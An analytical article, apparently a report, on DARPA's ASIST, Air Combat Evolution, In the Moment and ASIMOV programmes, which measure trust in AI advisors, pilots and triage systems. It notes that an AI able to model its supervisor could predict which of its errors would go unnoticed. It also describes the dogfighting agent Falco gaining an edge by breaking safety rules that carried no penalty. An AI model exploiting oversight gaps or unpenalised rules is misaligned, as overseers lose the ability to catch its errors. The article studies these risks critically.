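The final study replaced rescue with bomb disposal. Players could carry tools in only two of the three colours, so they needed one another's help with many bombs. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, analysed 1,095 completed missions by 276 people, with two agents as advisors. They found no clear performance benefit over what might be expected of human-only teams, but they were mainly studying players' opinions and did not test this directly.

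A team's score explained 28% to 40% of the additional variation in how players rated their own teamwork, but at most 1.3% in how they rated the advisor. Players apparently gave the advisor neither credit nor blame for the score, which would have been reasonable if its advice made no difference.

The experiments may also have been a poor test of DARPA's idea. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the interactions could be resolved, perhaps optimally, without any theory of mind. If so, the null results are weak evidence about tasks where it is essential. The study with reversed legends did make beliefs matter, but its agents only watched. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Adam Fouse of Aptima called AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time "a bit limited".

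### A machine that watches its human teammates

In ASIST a machine monitors people, which could improve their oversight of machines. Huang's paper opens with the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which automation pitched the aircraft towards the ground and 346 people died. It describes a hypothetical system that could infer what the pilots believed about the fault and help them fix it. Similar software could warn a supervisor who thinks a drone is waiting for approval when it is already moving.

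The same ability could weaken oversight, because a machine that can infer what its supervisor believes could also predict which of its errors the supervisor would miss. The ASIST researchers did not test for this, and nothing suggests that their agents did it.

Privacy is a more immediate problem. In its call, DARPA asked for individual profiles of teammates, covering their expertise, limitations and common behaviours, and allowed sensors that monitor people's physical state. Freeman and colleagues collected answers to 469 survey items and recorded video and speech. The Southern California agent used profiles of players' anger and anxiety. Bendell and colleagues argued that profiles can immediately give an agent the kind of knowledge that human teammates build up over many missions together, but human teammates don't usually keep that knowledge in a file that a commander could ask to see.

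The researchers dealt with privacy mainly by following the normal rules for experiments. Huang reported that participants had consented to the release of their data. Pynadath and colleagues had approval from their institutions' ethics boards and from the Army office that protects research subjects. Those rules protect volunteers who can leave, but a soldier might be unable to refuse a coach or to stop its notes about anxiety from affecting a promotion. In the main evaluations, the researchers concentrated on accuracy, performance and acceptance, and wrote little about manipulation or about privacy outside the laboratory.

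Manipulation is easier to judge in particular messages. If the agent tells Blue that Red uses block 1 for empty rooms, Blue learns a fact and can check it with Red. Praise for an anxious player, by contrast, is meant to change how hard the player tries. A developer who has to get 95% of users to report trust has a reason to choose whatever wording works on each person, whether or not it leaves them better informed.

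The players also had little power to correct their coach. In the bomb-disposal study, they could answer the agent only by choosing from replies it had prepared. If it misread a player's intentions and none of the replies covered this, the player had no way to tell it. Bendell and colleagues limited the replies because the agents could not reliably understand free text in real time, a problem that language models have since solved in large part. The researchers also acknowledged that the pop-up messages could seem intrusive.

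### Public data and simulated soldiers

DARPA expected ASIST to be fundamental research and planned no restrictions on publication. Arizona State University released a dataset from 1,160 games, which it described as the largest public dataset on human-AI teams. The software for the Study 3 missions, apart from Minecraft, is open source, according to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023).

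Researchers who study teams have been the main users. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025) used the Study 3 transcripts to predict which teams would do well. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025) compared teams of simulated people, run by language models, with the real teams. DARPA, the National Science Foundation, the Sloan Foundation and Microsoft helped fund the second project.

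There is little sign that alignment researchers adopted ASIST's methods, but clearer evidence that their work influenced ASIST. Elliott and Sandberg listed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the Berkeley theory, among the ways an agent could learn about a team. They also warned against relying on predefined reward functions, citing a 2016 article by Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and proposed training agents interactively from human feedback instead.

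Military work that followed ASIST has relied heavily on simulated people. DARPA's *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* set out a plan for "digital twins" of teams, which would show how different people might behave with different AI agents. Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues worked on this at Aptima and Arizona State, the two organisations that had run ASIST's experiments (*Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, 2024). By January 2025, another group had run about 700 simulations with two digital people and one AI agent, in settings such as search and rescue (FAIS Lab, *VirT-Lab Project*, 2025). *Compound AI for Decision Advantage* (Volkova, Cassani and colleagues, 2025) then proposed using such twins to model military operations.

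Aptima also won a DARPA contract for ADAPT, a system to help forces reassign resources during a battle. Aptima described ADAPT as closely tied to ASIST, which was still running at the time.

Experimenters can run hundreds of simulated soldiers without recruiting anyone or asking for consent to monitoring. But if simulated soldiers trust advice more readily than real ones do, developers will design agents that suit the simulation better than they suit real teams. Checking for this difference still requires recordings of real teams, like those from ASIST.

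## Air Combat Evolution: measuring trust in an AI fighter pilot

Players in ASIST risked only points if they ignored their artificial coach. In Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which DARPA also launched in 2019, pilots were to sit in a fighter jet while an AI flew it through a dogfight, a close-range battle in which each aircraft tries to point its guns at the other. DARPA said it aimed to increase pilots' trust in autonomous combat systems.

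Real dogfights will probably be rare in future, according to DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), but new pilots still learn to fight them because they are a hard test of performance and trust. DARPA wanted AI to pass the same test so that pilots could leave split-second manoeuvring to the AI and command several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit.

*ACE*, DARPA's web page for the programme, describes a division of labour in which a person may choose the strategy, targets and weapons while the machine handles the details of manoeuvre and tactics. DARPA also planned to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" pilots' trust in the AI. When pilots trust the AI too much, calibrating their trust means lowering it, which conflicts with the aim of increasing it.

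DARPA expected trust to be harder to achieve than skill. Warwick reported in *DARPA’s ACE Wants To Automate Dogfighting To Empower AI* that the agency considered dogfighting easier to automate than it looks because it has a limited range of possible solutions. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed the programme, said the tests would become harder only after pilots were confident in the AI's simpler behaviour.

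### Five wins in a simulator

DARPA began with a competition in simulation. It said in *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019) that it hoped to reach AI developers who did not usually work for the Pentagon. The agency chose eight teams, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin.

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and practice opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built. The weakest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The strongest learned by fighting earlier versions of itself, and moved on to a harder version of the task each time it won often enough.

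At the first trial, in November 2019, the teams' agents struggled just to fly. In August 2020 Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems, won the tournament and then beat an F-16 instructor pilot 5–0. The pilot, known only by the call sign Banger, had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft.

Nobody fired a gun. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone that extended one degree to each side of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

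(3000 − d) / 2500

This is 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. The cone is only about 17 feet across at its near end and 105 feet at its far end, so an aircraft stops doing damage if its nose wobbles slightly. Falco had practised on at least four billion training examples, against 102 other agents, and it aimed better than any of its opponents. Falco's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited its smoother control in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times a second.

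Falco also had advantages that it would lose in a real fight. The simulator gave it the exact positions and movements of both aircraft, without the errors of real sensors, while Banger had a virtual-reality headset and replica controls. Other conditions favoured Banger, who did not have to endure the acceleration of hard turns and could change tactics between fights, while Falco could not learn during the event.

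Pope and colleagues' agent, which came second in the tournament, also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0, so the result was probably not a fluke of one program. But Javorsek told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

### Skill and obedience to the rules

In training, Air Force pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles of more than 135 degrees, which are close to head-on. The simulator enforced neither rule, and Javorsek said both aircraft routinely broke them. Banger explained that following the rules builds habits, so a pilot may hesitate to take a shot that risks a collision, and that the AI exploited this. Some of Falco's apparent skill therefore came from taking shots that its opponent had learned to avoid.

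The simulator did enforce a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, and any aircraft that went below it lost the fight. Heron's agents had broken this limit in almost half of the defensive situations in earlier trials, so the company concentrated on it before the final. In the fifth fight, Banger tried to draw Falco down to the limit, but Falco stayed above it. The agent had learned to obey this rule because breaking it meant losing, but it ignored rules that carried no penalty, and the 5–0 score does not reflect this difference.

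The rules mattered much more when ACE moved to real aircraft, because a collision in flight could kill people. In December 2022, its agents first controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first tests of their kind. The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disconnect the AI.

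Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in a video quoted by The Debrief that the team had flown dynamic combat manoeuvres safely and complied with American norms for the safe and ethical use of autonomous technology. The Air Force does not appear to have published the full list of limits the agents had to obey, and it has not published the score. When reporters asked who had won, ACE's new manager, Ryan Hefron, replied that the purpose was to show that the AI could be tested safely, according to DailyAI's *DARPA tested an AI-piloted F-16 jet in human vs AI dogfight*.

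The public evidence that these agents fight well therefore comes mainly from the simulator, while the evidence that they follow the rules comes mainly from the flights. Together, they don't show that one agent can fight like Falco and follow the rules, because an agent that has to keep its distance must give up some of Falco's best shots.

The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. This is encouraging, but the Air Force counted only 21 test flights in the programme's first year on the X-62A. Even if all 21 had included a dogfight and the AI had a 13% chance of needing correction on each, it would have had about a 5% chance of completing them all without one (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The engineers also kept changing the software, so the flights tested different versions of the agent rather than one finished version.

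Javorsek made a similar point about numbers after leaving DARPA. *Calibrated Trust vs Blind Faith* (Javorsek, 2022) cites an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to prove itself at least as trustworthy as a human driver. The estimate comes from the research organisation RAND and assumes that nobody dies in those miles. At the time, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives roughly the distance needed to be 95% confident that the car is no worse, which is 275 million miles. The Air Force had one or two aircraft for testing AI pilots, and Javorsek wanted it to convert whole squadrons.

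### Measuring trust during a flight

DARPA wanted to measure pilots' trust in the AI without interrupting a dogfight to ask them about it. Researchers therefore gave the pilot a second job, managing a wider mission from the cockpit while the AI fought. Pilots who trusted the AI would presumably spend more time on the mission and less on checking it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of such methods, explains that when people look at a machine's work more often, researchers interpret this as a sign of lower trust.

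The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory ran the flights in jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. In early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's commands. This let the pilot in the back experience the AI's decisions in a real dogfight before engineers had connected the software to the controls.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (2022), Highland, Schnell and colleagues tested nine pilots in nine short scenarios. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload from moment to moment, and scored their performance on the mission task. They proposed three signs of trust: whether pilots disconnected the AI, how much they cross-checked it, and their mental workload. They compared these signs with the pilots' questionnaire answers. The Air Force's Test Pilot School paid for the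 experiment and supplied the pilots.

The study's abstract gives no values for these measures, and no trust scores from the X-62A flights appear to be public. More importantly, Highland and colleagues had not yet worked out how to tell appropriate trust from too much or too little. A pilot who hardly looks at the AI may have good reason to trust it, may be complacent, or may be too busy with the mission.

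SoarTech, which DARPA hired to measure and calibrate pilots' trust, used a definition that does make this distinction. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) took it from a 2020 paper by Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada. The definition compares the pilot's chance of success, the AI's chance and the pilot's estimate of the AI's chance. The figures below are invented.

| Pilot's chance | AI's chance | Pilot's estimate of the AI's chance | Result |
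|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90% | Too much trust: the pilot leaves the AI in control but should fly |
| 50% | 70% | 30% | Too little trust: the pilot flies but should leave the AI in control |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | No error: the pilot overrates the AI but still correctly decides to fly |

Using this definition in flight requires a good estimate of how likely the AI is to win from its current position. SoarTech's virtual-reality test display showed such an estimate for the next 30 seconds. It also showed whether the AI was on the offensive or the defensive and warned of hard turns. Pilots found the offensive-defensive indicator useful, but the win estimate was difficult to calculate and would be useful only if reliable. Taylor also noted that the display would sometimes have to prompt pilots to trust the AI less.

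A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, tested an aid meant to guide pilots' attention. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) describes how pilots worked on combat tasks during live manoeuvres while an AI appeared to control the jet. With the aid, pilots did better at their tasks, had a lower workload and trusted the AI more. The first two results are real benefits, but the extra trust is hard to judge because the AI's control was only simulated.

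Javorsek had also suggested a simpler measure, hours of flight per disengagement, adapted from the miles per disengagement that self-driving car companies count. It is easy to collect, but it depends on the pilot's trust as well as the AI's ability, so the same AI would score better with a pilot who never intervenes than with a nervous one.

### What a pilot can correct in a second

DARPA describes the pilot in its latest tests as "on the loop", able to intervene but not asked to approve each action. In a dogfight, the pilot may have almost no time to intervene.

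The Air Force said that the X-62A and its opponent came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, the gap was closing at 1,760 feet per second. If neither had turned, they would have reached the 500-foot limit 0.85 seconds later. In that time a safety pilot would have to notice the danger, disconnect the AI and turn the jet, so to be safe, the pilot must intervene before the AI has clearly made a mistake.

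Taylor reported that the dogfighting software reassessed its situation constantly, often in less than a second, so the display had to change more slowly for pilots to follow it. Even a better display could give them only a simplified and slightly late account of what the AI was doing.

Critics of autonomous weapons have cited older systems to argue that such supervision can become nominal. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems such as the Patriot. They concluded that automation had left operators with a minimal role in specific decisions to use force, and that people had come to accept this as normal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a related injustice, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a machine they could barely control.

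Kendall accepted much of the critics' description but drew a different conclusion. In December 2023 he said that people could supervise an AI in combat but would lose if they tried to intervene. After riding in the X-62A in May 2024, he told the Associated Press that he would trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. He also said there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. These statements are compatible only if people exercise most of that oversight before the fight, by deciding what the AI may attack, where and under what limits.

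That is close to DARPA's answer, which leaves the slower decisions about strategy and targets to people. Lockheed Martin and the Iowa laboratory have tried this approach in flight. According to UK Defence Journal, a "battle manager" in one jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled jets, which then worked together against two simulated enemies.

Having the pilot decide whether to attack while the AI flies the aircraft works reasonably well against a known enemy in otherwise empty sky, because an AI that turns more sharply than expected is still attacking the same target. It works less well when something changes after the fight begins, for example when a friendly aircraft arrives or the enemy tries to surrender, because the person best placed to notice may be directing another aircraft.

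ACE's approach to trust adds to this difficulty. The programme treated attention to other tasks as a sign of trust, and aimed to free pilots for those tasks. But a pilot on the loop oversees the AI by checking on it, so a pilot who trusts it more will usually oversee it less. That is acceptable if the AI is reliable, or if something else warns the pilot in time. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* lists delayed intervention among the effects of too much trust. It recommends deciding in advance, through training and rules for particular situations, when the pilot or the machine should have authority.

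Another automatic system is a more realistic safeguard than a person against errors that unfold in less than a second. Auto-GCAS, which pulls an F-16 away from the ground, already works this way. Such a system can enforce a minimum distance or altitude, but it cannot determine whether the pilot would still want the attack to go ahead.

### From one test jet to a fleet

On 16 July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is part of the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), a joint project with the Air Force that began under ACE. Unlike the one-of-a-kind X-62A, the VENOM jets are ordinary F-16s with an added kit, which connects the AI to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

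VENOM partly addresses the shortage of test aircraft that Javorsek complained about. More flying will give better estimates of how often pilots have to intervene, provided the Air Force also records whether they intervened at the right times.

DARPA will now use the jets in its follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which will test several AI agents in flight and prepare for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported in September that AI-enabled systems routinely fly mock dogfights. The next step is combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other with radar and other sensors and attack with missiles.

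Longer distances should give a supervisor more time, but they also make it harder to check the target. A dogfighting pilot can often see the other aircraft, but beyond visual range the pilot and the AI may depend on the same sensor data, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. A pilot who approves the target may then only repeat the AI's mistake. James Valpiani, AIR's outgoing manager, acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

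Patrick Highland, who took over from him, appears to be the first author of the trust experiment with nine pilots. DARPA's short profile *Patrick Highland* lists a doctorate in industrial engineering from Iowa, more than 3,300 flight hours and a wish to integrate "super intelligence" into future autonomous aircraft. AIR thus has a manager who knows that measuring trust does not show whether the trust is justified, but the programme may still not measure the difference between trust and justified trust.

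### What ACE borrowed and what others took from it

DARPA's influence on this research is unusually clear because the agency chose the dogfight, commissioned the simulator and made trust a separate part of the programme before the researchers had any results. But most of the technical ideas came from civilian work. The simulator used open-source flight software and followed conventions from OpenAI's Gym, a toolkit for reinforcement learning. Lockheed Martin's agent used soft actor-critic, a learning method from Berkeley, and Javorsek took his measure of disengagements from self-driving cars.

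There is little sign that civilian alignment researchers have taken anything specific from ACE in return. Falco's selective obedience is a good example of an incomplete reward function, but they already had many. The trust measures have mainly interested other military researchers. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) cited ACE as an example of why measuring trust objectively in real time matters. They had 28 people, half of them military pilots, direct four simulated uncrewed aircraft against air defences. They varied the accuracy of the system's advice on which targets were real so that they could compare participants' trust in the system with how much trust its accuracy warranted.

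Highland and colleagues suggested that their measures could also help people who supervise robots or automated trading. This is plausible because both involve watching a fast machine while doing other work, but a trading firm would need its own evidence of when staff should intervene. Secrecy also limits what civilians can reuse. The papers by DeMay, Pope and their colleagues are public, but the laboratory's final report on the AlphaDogfight Trials is marked for official use only.

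## In the Moment: matching a machine's triage choices to a trusted medic's

In Air Combat Evolution, DARPA could measure an AI pilot's skill separately from people's trust in it, because a dogfight has a winner. In battlefield triage, experienced medics disagree about which casualties to treat first, and often nobody can say for certain who was right, even afterwards. In March 2022 DARPA launched In the Moment (ITM) to develop software for such decisions, and it adopted the word "alignment" for what it wanted to measure.

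In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA used "alignment" more narrowly than most civilian researchers do, to mean how closely a machine's way of deciding resembles that of a trusted person or group. DARPA hypothesised that people would more readily delegate to a machine if this resemblance was close. It wanted "human-off-the-loop" systems, which decide without anyone approving or supervising the decision, and it excluded approaches that needed a person to make the difficult choices.

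The agency gave two examples of eventual uses. Soldiers with little medical training could rely on software modelled on a group of experienced medics. A surgeon commanding a combat hospital could have software tuned to decide as the surgeon would, since superiors would probably hold the surgeon responsible for its decisions. Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, said in DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) that fixed rules would not be enough because a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next. Traffic rules, by contrast, rarely change, so developers can build into a self-driving car how much risk it should accept.

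### Scoring a machine without an answer key

DARPA took its method from medical imaging. Radiologists often draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers compare a program's line with the spread of the experts' lines. A program whose lines consistently fall within that spread counts as comparable to a human expert.

For triage, researchers first choose attributes on which decision-makers differ, such as how much risk they accept. They then give medics scenarios with a few possible answers, each of which reveals something about an attribute. The machine answers the same questions and gets an alignment score from 0 to 1 for how closely its answers match the medics'. The approach resembles inverse reinforcement learning but produces a profile of the medic rather than a reward function.

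The comparison with radiology is imperfect. Experts' outlines of an organ cluster around its real edge, but there may be no correct answer when medics disagree about whether to save an attacker or a victim. A machine whose choice falls within the range of the medics' choices has only made a choice that some medics would have made.

The spread of medics' views may be badly estimated, because DARPA expected the evaluation team to supply only three to five trusted medics. If one medic in five holds a particular view, the chance that a group of five includes nobody who holds it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the first phase, the machine also needed to match only the largest cluster of medics, so it did not have to match a minority view even when the group included one.

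### One ambulance and two patients

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) uses a dilemma set outside a rural shop. The area's only emergency medical technician has just loaded a wounded person into the ambulance when a partner reports a second patient inside the shop, in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for only one of them, and police say the first patient is an armed robber who shot the second, the shop's clerk.

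The choice depends partly on how much the technician values continuing care (staying with a patient once treatment has begun) and merit (favouring people who behaved well or were not to blame). *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from Kitware, a software company with an ITM contract, describes a way to base a decision on such attributes. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and the program picks the option closest to a chosen person's profile. In the invented figures below, the distance is the sum of the differences on the two attributes.

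| | Continuing care | Merit | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A's profile | 0.8 | 0.3 | | |
| Medic B's profile | 0.4 | 0.9 | | |
| Keep the robber | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Switch to the clerk | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A machine with A's profile takes the robber to hospital, and one with B's profile takes the clerk.

A medic who cares strongly about both values, scoring 0.9 on each, is harder to imitate. The distance is 0.8 for the robber and 0.7 for the clerk, so the machine chooses the clerk. No medic has checked the language model's ratings, and a small difference in one of them can decide who goes to hospital. If the model had rated the robber option at 0.3 for merit instead of 0.1, the distance would have been 0.6 and the robber would have got the ambulance.

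In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, Kitware argued that a single measure such as the probability of survival is not enough for real triage. The ambulance case supports this. The two patients are equally badly hurt, so the obvious alternative of saving as many people as possible does not determine which one to take.

### Steering language models towards a profile

Turek said in DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) that triage would probably need methods that "do not rely primarily on training data", because methods that do can be brittle. Kitware's researchers nevertheless used language models, which depend on enormous amounts of training data.

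Hu and colleagues tested four models on 62 scenarios covering six attributes: continuing care, fairness, risk aversion, following protocol, "moral desert" (their term for merit) and utilitarianism (the priority a person puts on the best outcome for the whole group). Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the answers as high or low on an attribute. To steer a model, the researchers described the attribute in its instructions and told it to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would.

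The researchers also tried a weighted vote. The model answered each question five times with the right instructions and five times with the opposite ones. Each answer counted for the chosen option if the model had the right instructions, and against it otherwise.

Suppose the target in the ambulance case is high continuing care. With the right instructions, the model chooses the robber twice and the clerk three times, so a simple majority would pick the clerk. With the opposite instructions, it chooses the clerk all five times. The weighted vote subtracts the second set of counts from the first, so the robber wins with 2 − 0 = 2 against the clerk's 3 − 5 = −2. This removes the model's general tendency to choose the clerk and leaves the effect of the instructions.

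The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the label, first for high targets and then for low ones. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | No steering | Instructions | Instructions and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6 / 39.4 | 58.3 / 38.6 | 46.5 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5 / 45.5 | 73.0 / 64.2 | 80.5 / 84.9 |
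| Llama 2 7B | 54.9 / 45.1 | 68.9 / 54.8 | 75.0 / 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 / 50.6 | 79.6 / 76.1 | 83.0 / 86.4 |

Without steering, a model decides the same way whatever the target, so its two scores add up to 100. Steering improves greatly on that baseline for every model except Falcon. For Llama 2 13B, five answers with the right instructions did no better than one, so its further gain from the vote came from the opposite instructions.

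The averages give each attribute equal weight, although protocol had three scenarios and utilitarianism had 21. A mistake on a protocol question therefore lowered the average seven times as much as a mistake on a utilitarianism question. The scores also measure agreement with the people who wrote the scenarios. Hu and colleagues left a comparison with human decision-makers for later work.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same triage data. With instructions alone, accuracy rose from about 50% to 75.0% for Mistral 7B, 65.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, 75.3% for Qwen2.5 32B and 74.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than Mistral, a model one-tenth its size, whereas Hu and colleagues had found the larger Llama model easier to steer in their own tests. The best result, 82.6%, came from a version of Kaleido, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues had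 developed to judge which human values bear on a choice.

Ravichandran and colleagues also had the models answer opinion surveys as a member of a particular group would. Steering helped much less on these surveys. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to answer as someone with an income of at least $100,000 lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 56.4%. The triage instructions described the attribute that a scenario tested, but with the survey instructions the model had to infer high earners' opinions. Matching real medics may be closer to the survey task, because a few attributes describe them only roughly. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledged that they had not linked their results to any clinical benefit.

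### Whom the medics would delegate to

In DARPA's main test, triage professionals would compare the decisions of an aligned machine, an unaligned baseline and a person, without knowing the source of each, and say which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA wanted them to prefer the aligned machine to the baseline 60% of the time in the first phase and 85% in the second.

Kitware reported that its aligned software outperformed baseline models and earned higher trust ratings in the first phase, but gave no figures. The evaluation team published figures from a later test in slides titled *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and an Army division in Hawaii, and reported results for 64.

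The participants first answered questions that measured four attributes: merit, priority for their own unit, concern for their own safety, and whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had. They then saw decisions made by machines that matched their answers closely, machines that matched them poorly, and a baseline. Given a choice between the aligned machine and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time, which was DARPA's target. The more closely a machine matched their answers, the more likely they were to choose it.

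Alignment correlated much more weakly with participants' trust ratings. The correlation was 0.22 for machines matched on one attribute and 0.23 for those matched on several, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. DARPA had set targets of 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second, though for a slightly different statistic.

These results are compatible because a forced choice shows only which of two machines a person prefers. A medic who trusts neither must still pick one, and may nearly always pick the one that seems slightly better.

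There is also some evidence that the attributes reflect how medics act as well as how they answer questionnaires. McVay and colleagues put medics in a virtual-reality emergency where they could move around and act freely. The medics' earlier answers predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated, though the slides do not show how large these effects were.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods in its own trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. Its announcement the following March, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, gave no results. The participants learned only after the exercise that they had been judging an AI. This kept prejudice about machines from affecting their answers, but the trials therefore cannot show whether a medic would knowingly hand over casualties to software.

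### Agreement and good judgement

DARPA started from the idea of a machine that resembles a trusted expert, but in the test by McVay and colleagues the machine resembled the person judging it. This makes approval easier to win, because people tend to think well of those who agree with them. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem with chatbots. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. A medic who worries too much about personal safety might gladly delegate to a machine that abandons casualties for the same reason.

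The researchers reply that alignment should add to competence, not replace it. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as AI "beyond competence", and in the hardest cases there is no correct answer that a more competent machine could find. This is a good reply for dilemmas like the robber and the clerk, but real triage also involves questions that do have answers, such as how long a casualty can safely wait. DARPA supplied the facts of each scenario as data and left perception out of the programme, so its main tests could not measure how often a machine would misread an injury.

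Researchers can measure unearned trust where they know the right answer. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compares doctors' reliance on two AI systems with whether the systems were correct. Over-reliance, meaning trust in a wrong answer, was 23.9% even for the better system. A similar test on the factual parts of triage would show whether medics overlook more mistakes when a machine shares their values.

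Explanations could help medics notice mistakes. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told the medical magazine Proto (2022) that people need to be able to interpret a model when one patient may have to die so that another can live. Hu and colleagues' system gives reasons with its decision, but it picks them at random from the answers that matched the winning option. In the weighted vote, answers given under the opposite instructions can change the decision without appearing in the explanation.

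### The patients' interests and the law

The casualties have the most at stake, but they have no say in the profile. The British trials also covered how medics weigh a patient's likely quality of life, which the patient might judge differently. Among possible future uses, McVay and colleagues list a "patient advocate", so far only an idea, which would bring the patient's own priorities into medical decisions.

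Some of the attributes also raise a legal problem. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, and it protects the enemy's wounded too. In one example by Ravichandran and colleagues, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The unsteered model treated the thief first because the thief's injuries were worse. When the researchers told it to reward merit, it treated the other person first. An army medic who made a badly wounded enemy wait for a lightly wounded comrade on similar grounds could break the law. In its question about loyalty to one's own side, Dstl avoided the clearest conflict by making the injuries comparable, so that loyalty only broke a tie.

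A bias can be measured without being copied. Once a profile is written down, a commander can set the priority it gives to the commander's own unit to zero, which is hard to do with a medic who is unaware of having such a priority. This is an advantage, but it also gives a lot of power to whoever controls the settings. Hu and colleagues warned that malicious users could align a model with harmful aims. Their weighted vote improved accuracy more for low targets, which include low fairness, than for high ones.

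### What the ethics advisers were asked to do

DARPA made ethics and policy a separate part of the programme from the start. In 2023 it gave the work to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, and to a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security research. They were to interpret military policy for the developers, examine the moral and legal implications of design choices as the developers made them, and hold events for outside experts. They were also to draft a certification model setting out what a triage machine must demonstrate before anyone uses it.

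DARPA presented this arrangement as an example for other programmes in a podcast episode, *Integrating ELSI* (ethical, legal and societal implications, 2024). In a later episode, *When should machines decide?* (2024), the advisers joined Patrick Shafto, who by then managed ITM, to discuss when people would delegate life-or-death decisions to AI. No certification model appears to be public, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the advisers changed.

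One question was what a medic should do when the machine seems wrong. Turek said in 2023 that he expected the research to support systems that people could choose to override, although the call had concentrated on systems that decide alone. Gerke asked whether the military would require medics to follow the machine even when they disagreed with it, and noted that automation bias can be especially common in emergencies. A right to override the machine would not fully solve this, because a medic who overrode it and lost the patient might have to explain why they had rejected a decision modelled on their own commander's judgement.

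### ASIMOV and the attempt to measure ethics

ITM researchers compare a machine's choices with a person's. DARPA has taken a different approach to autonomous weapons in its ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). ASIMOV's contractors are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a weapon is to act in it. They do not build weapons or the software that controls them.

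The contractors generate many increasingly difficult versions of a simulated scenario. In a hypothetical example, an armed drone might first find an enemy vehicle on an empty road, then the same vehicle beside a school, and then a vehicle whose crew may be trying to surrender. A benchmark would show the highest difficulty at which the drone still behaved acceptably.

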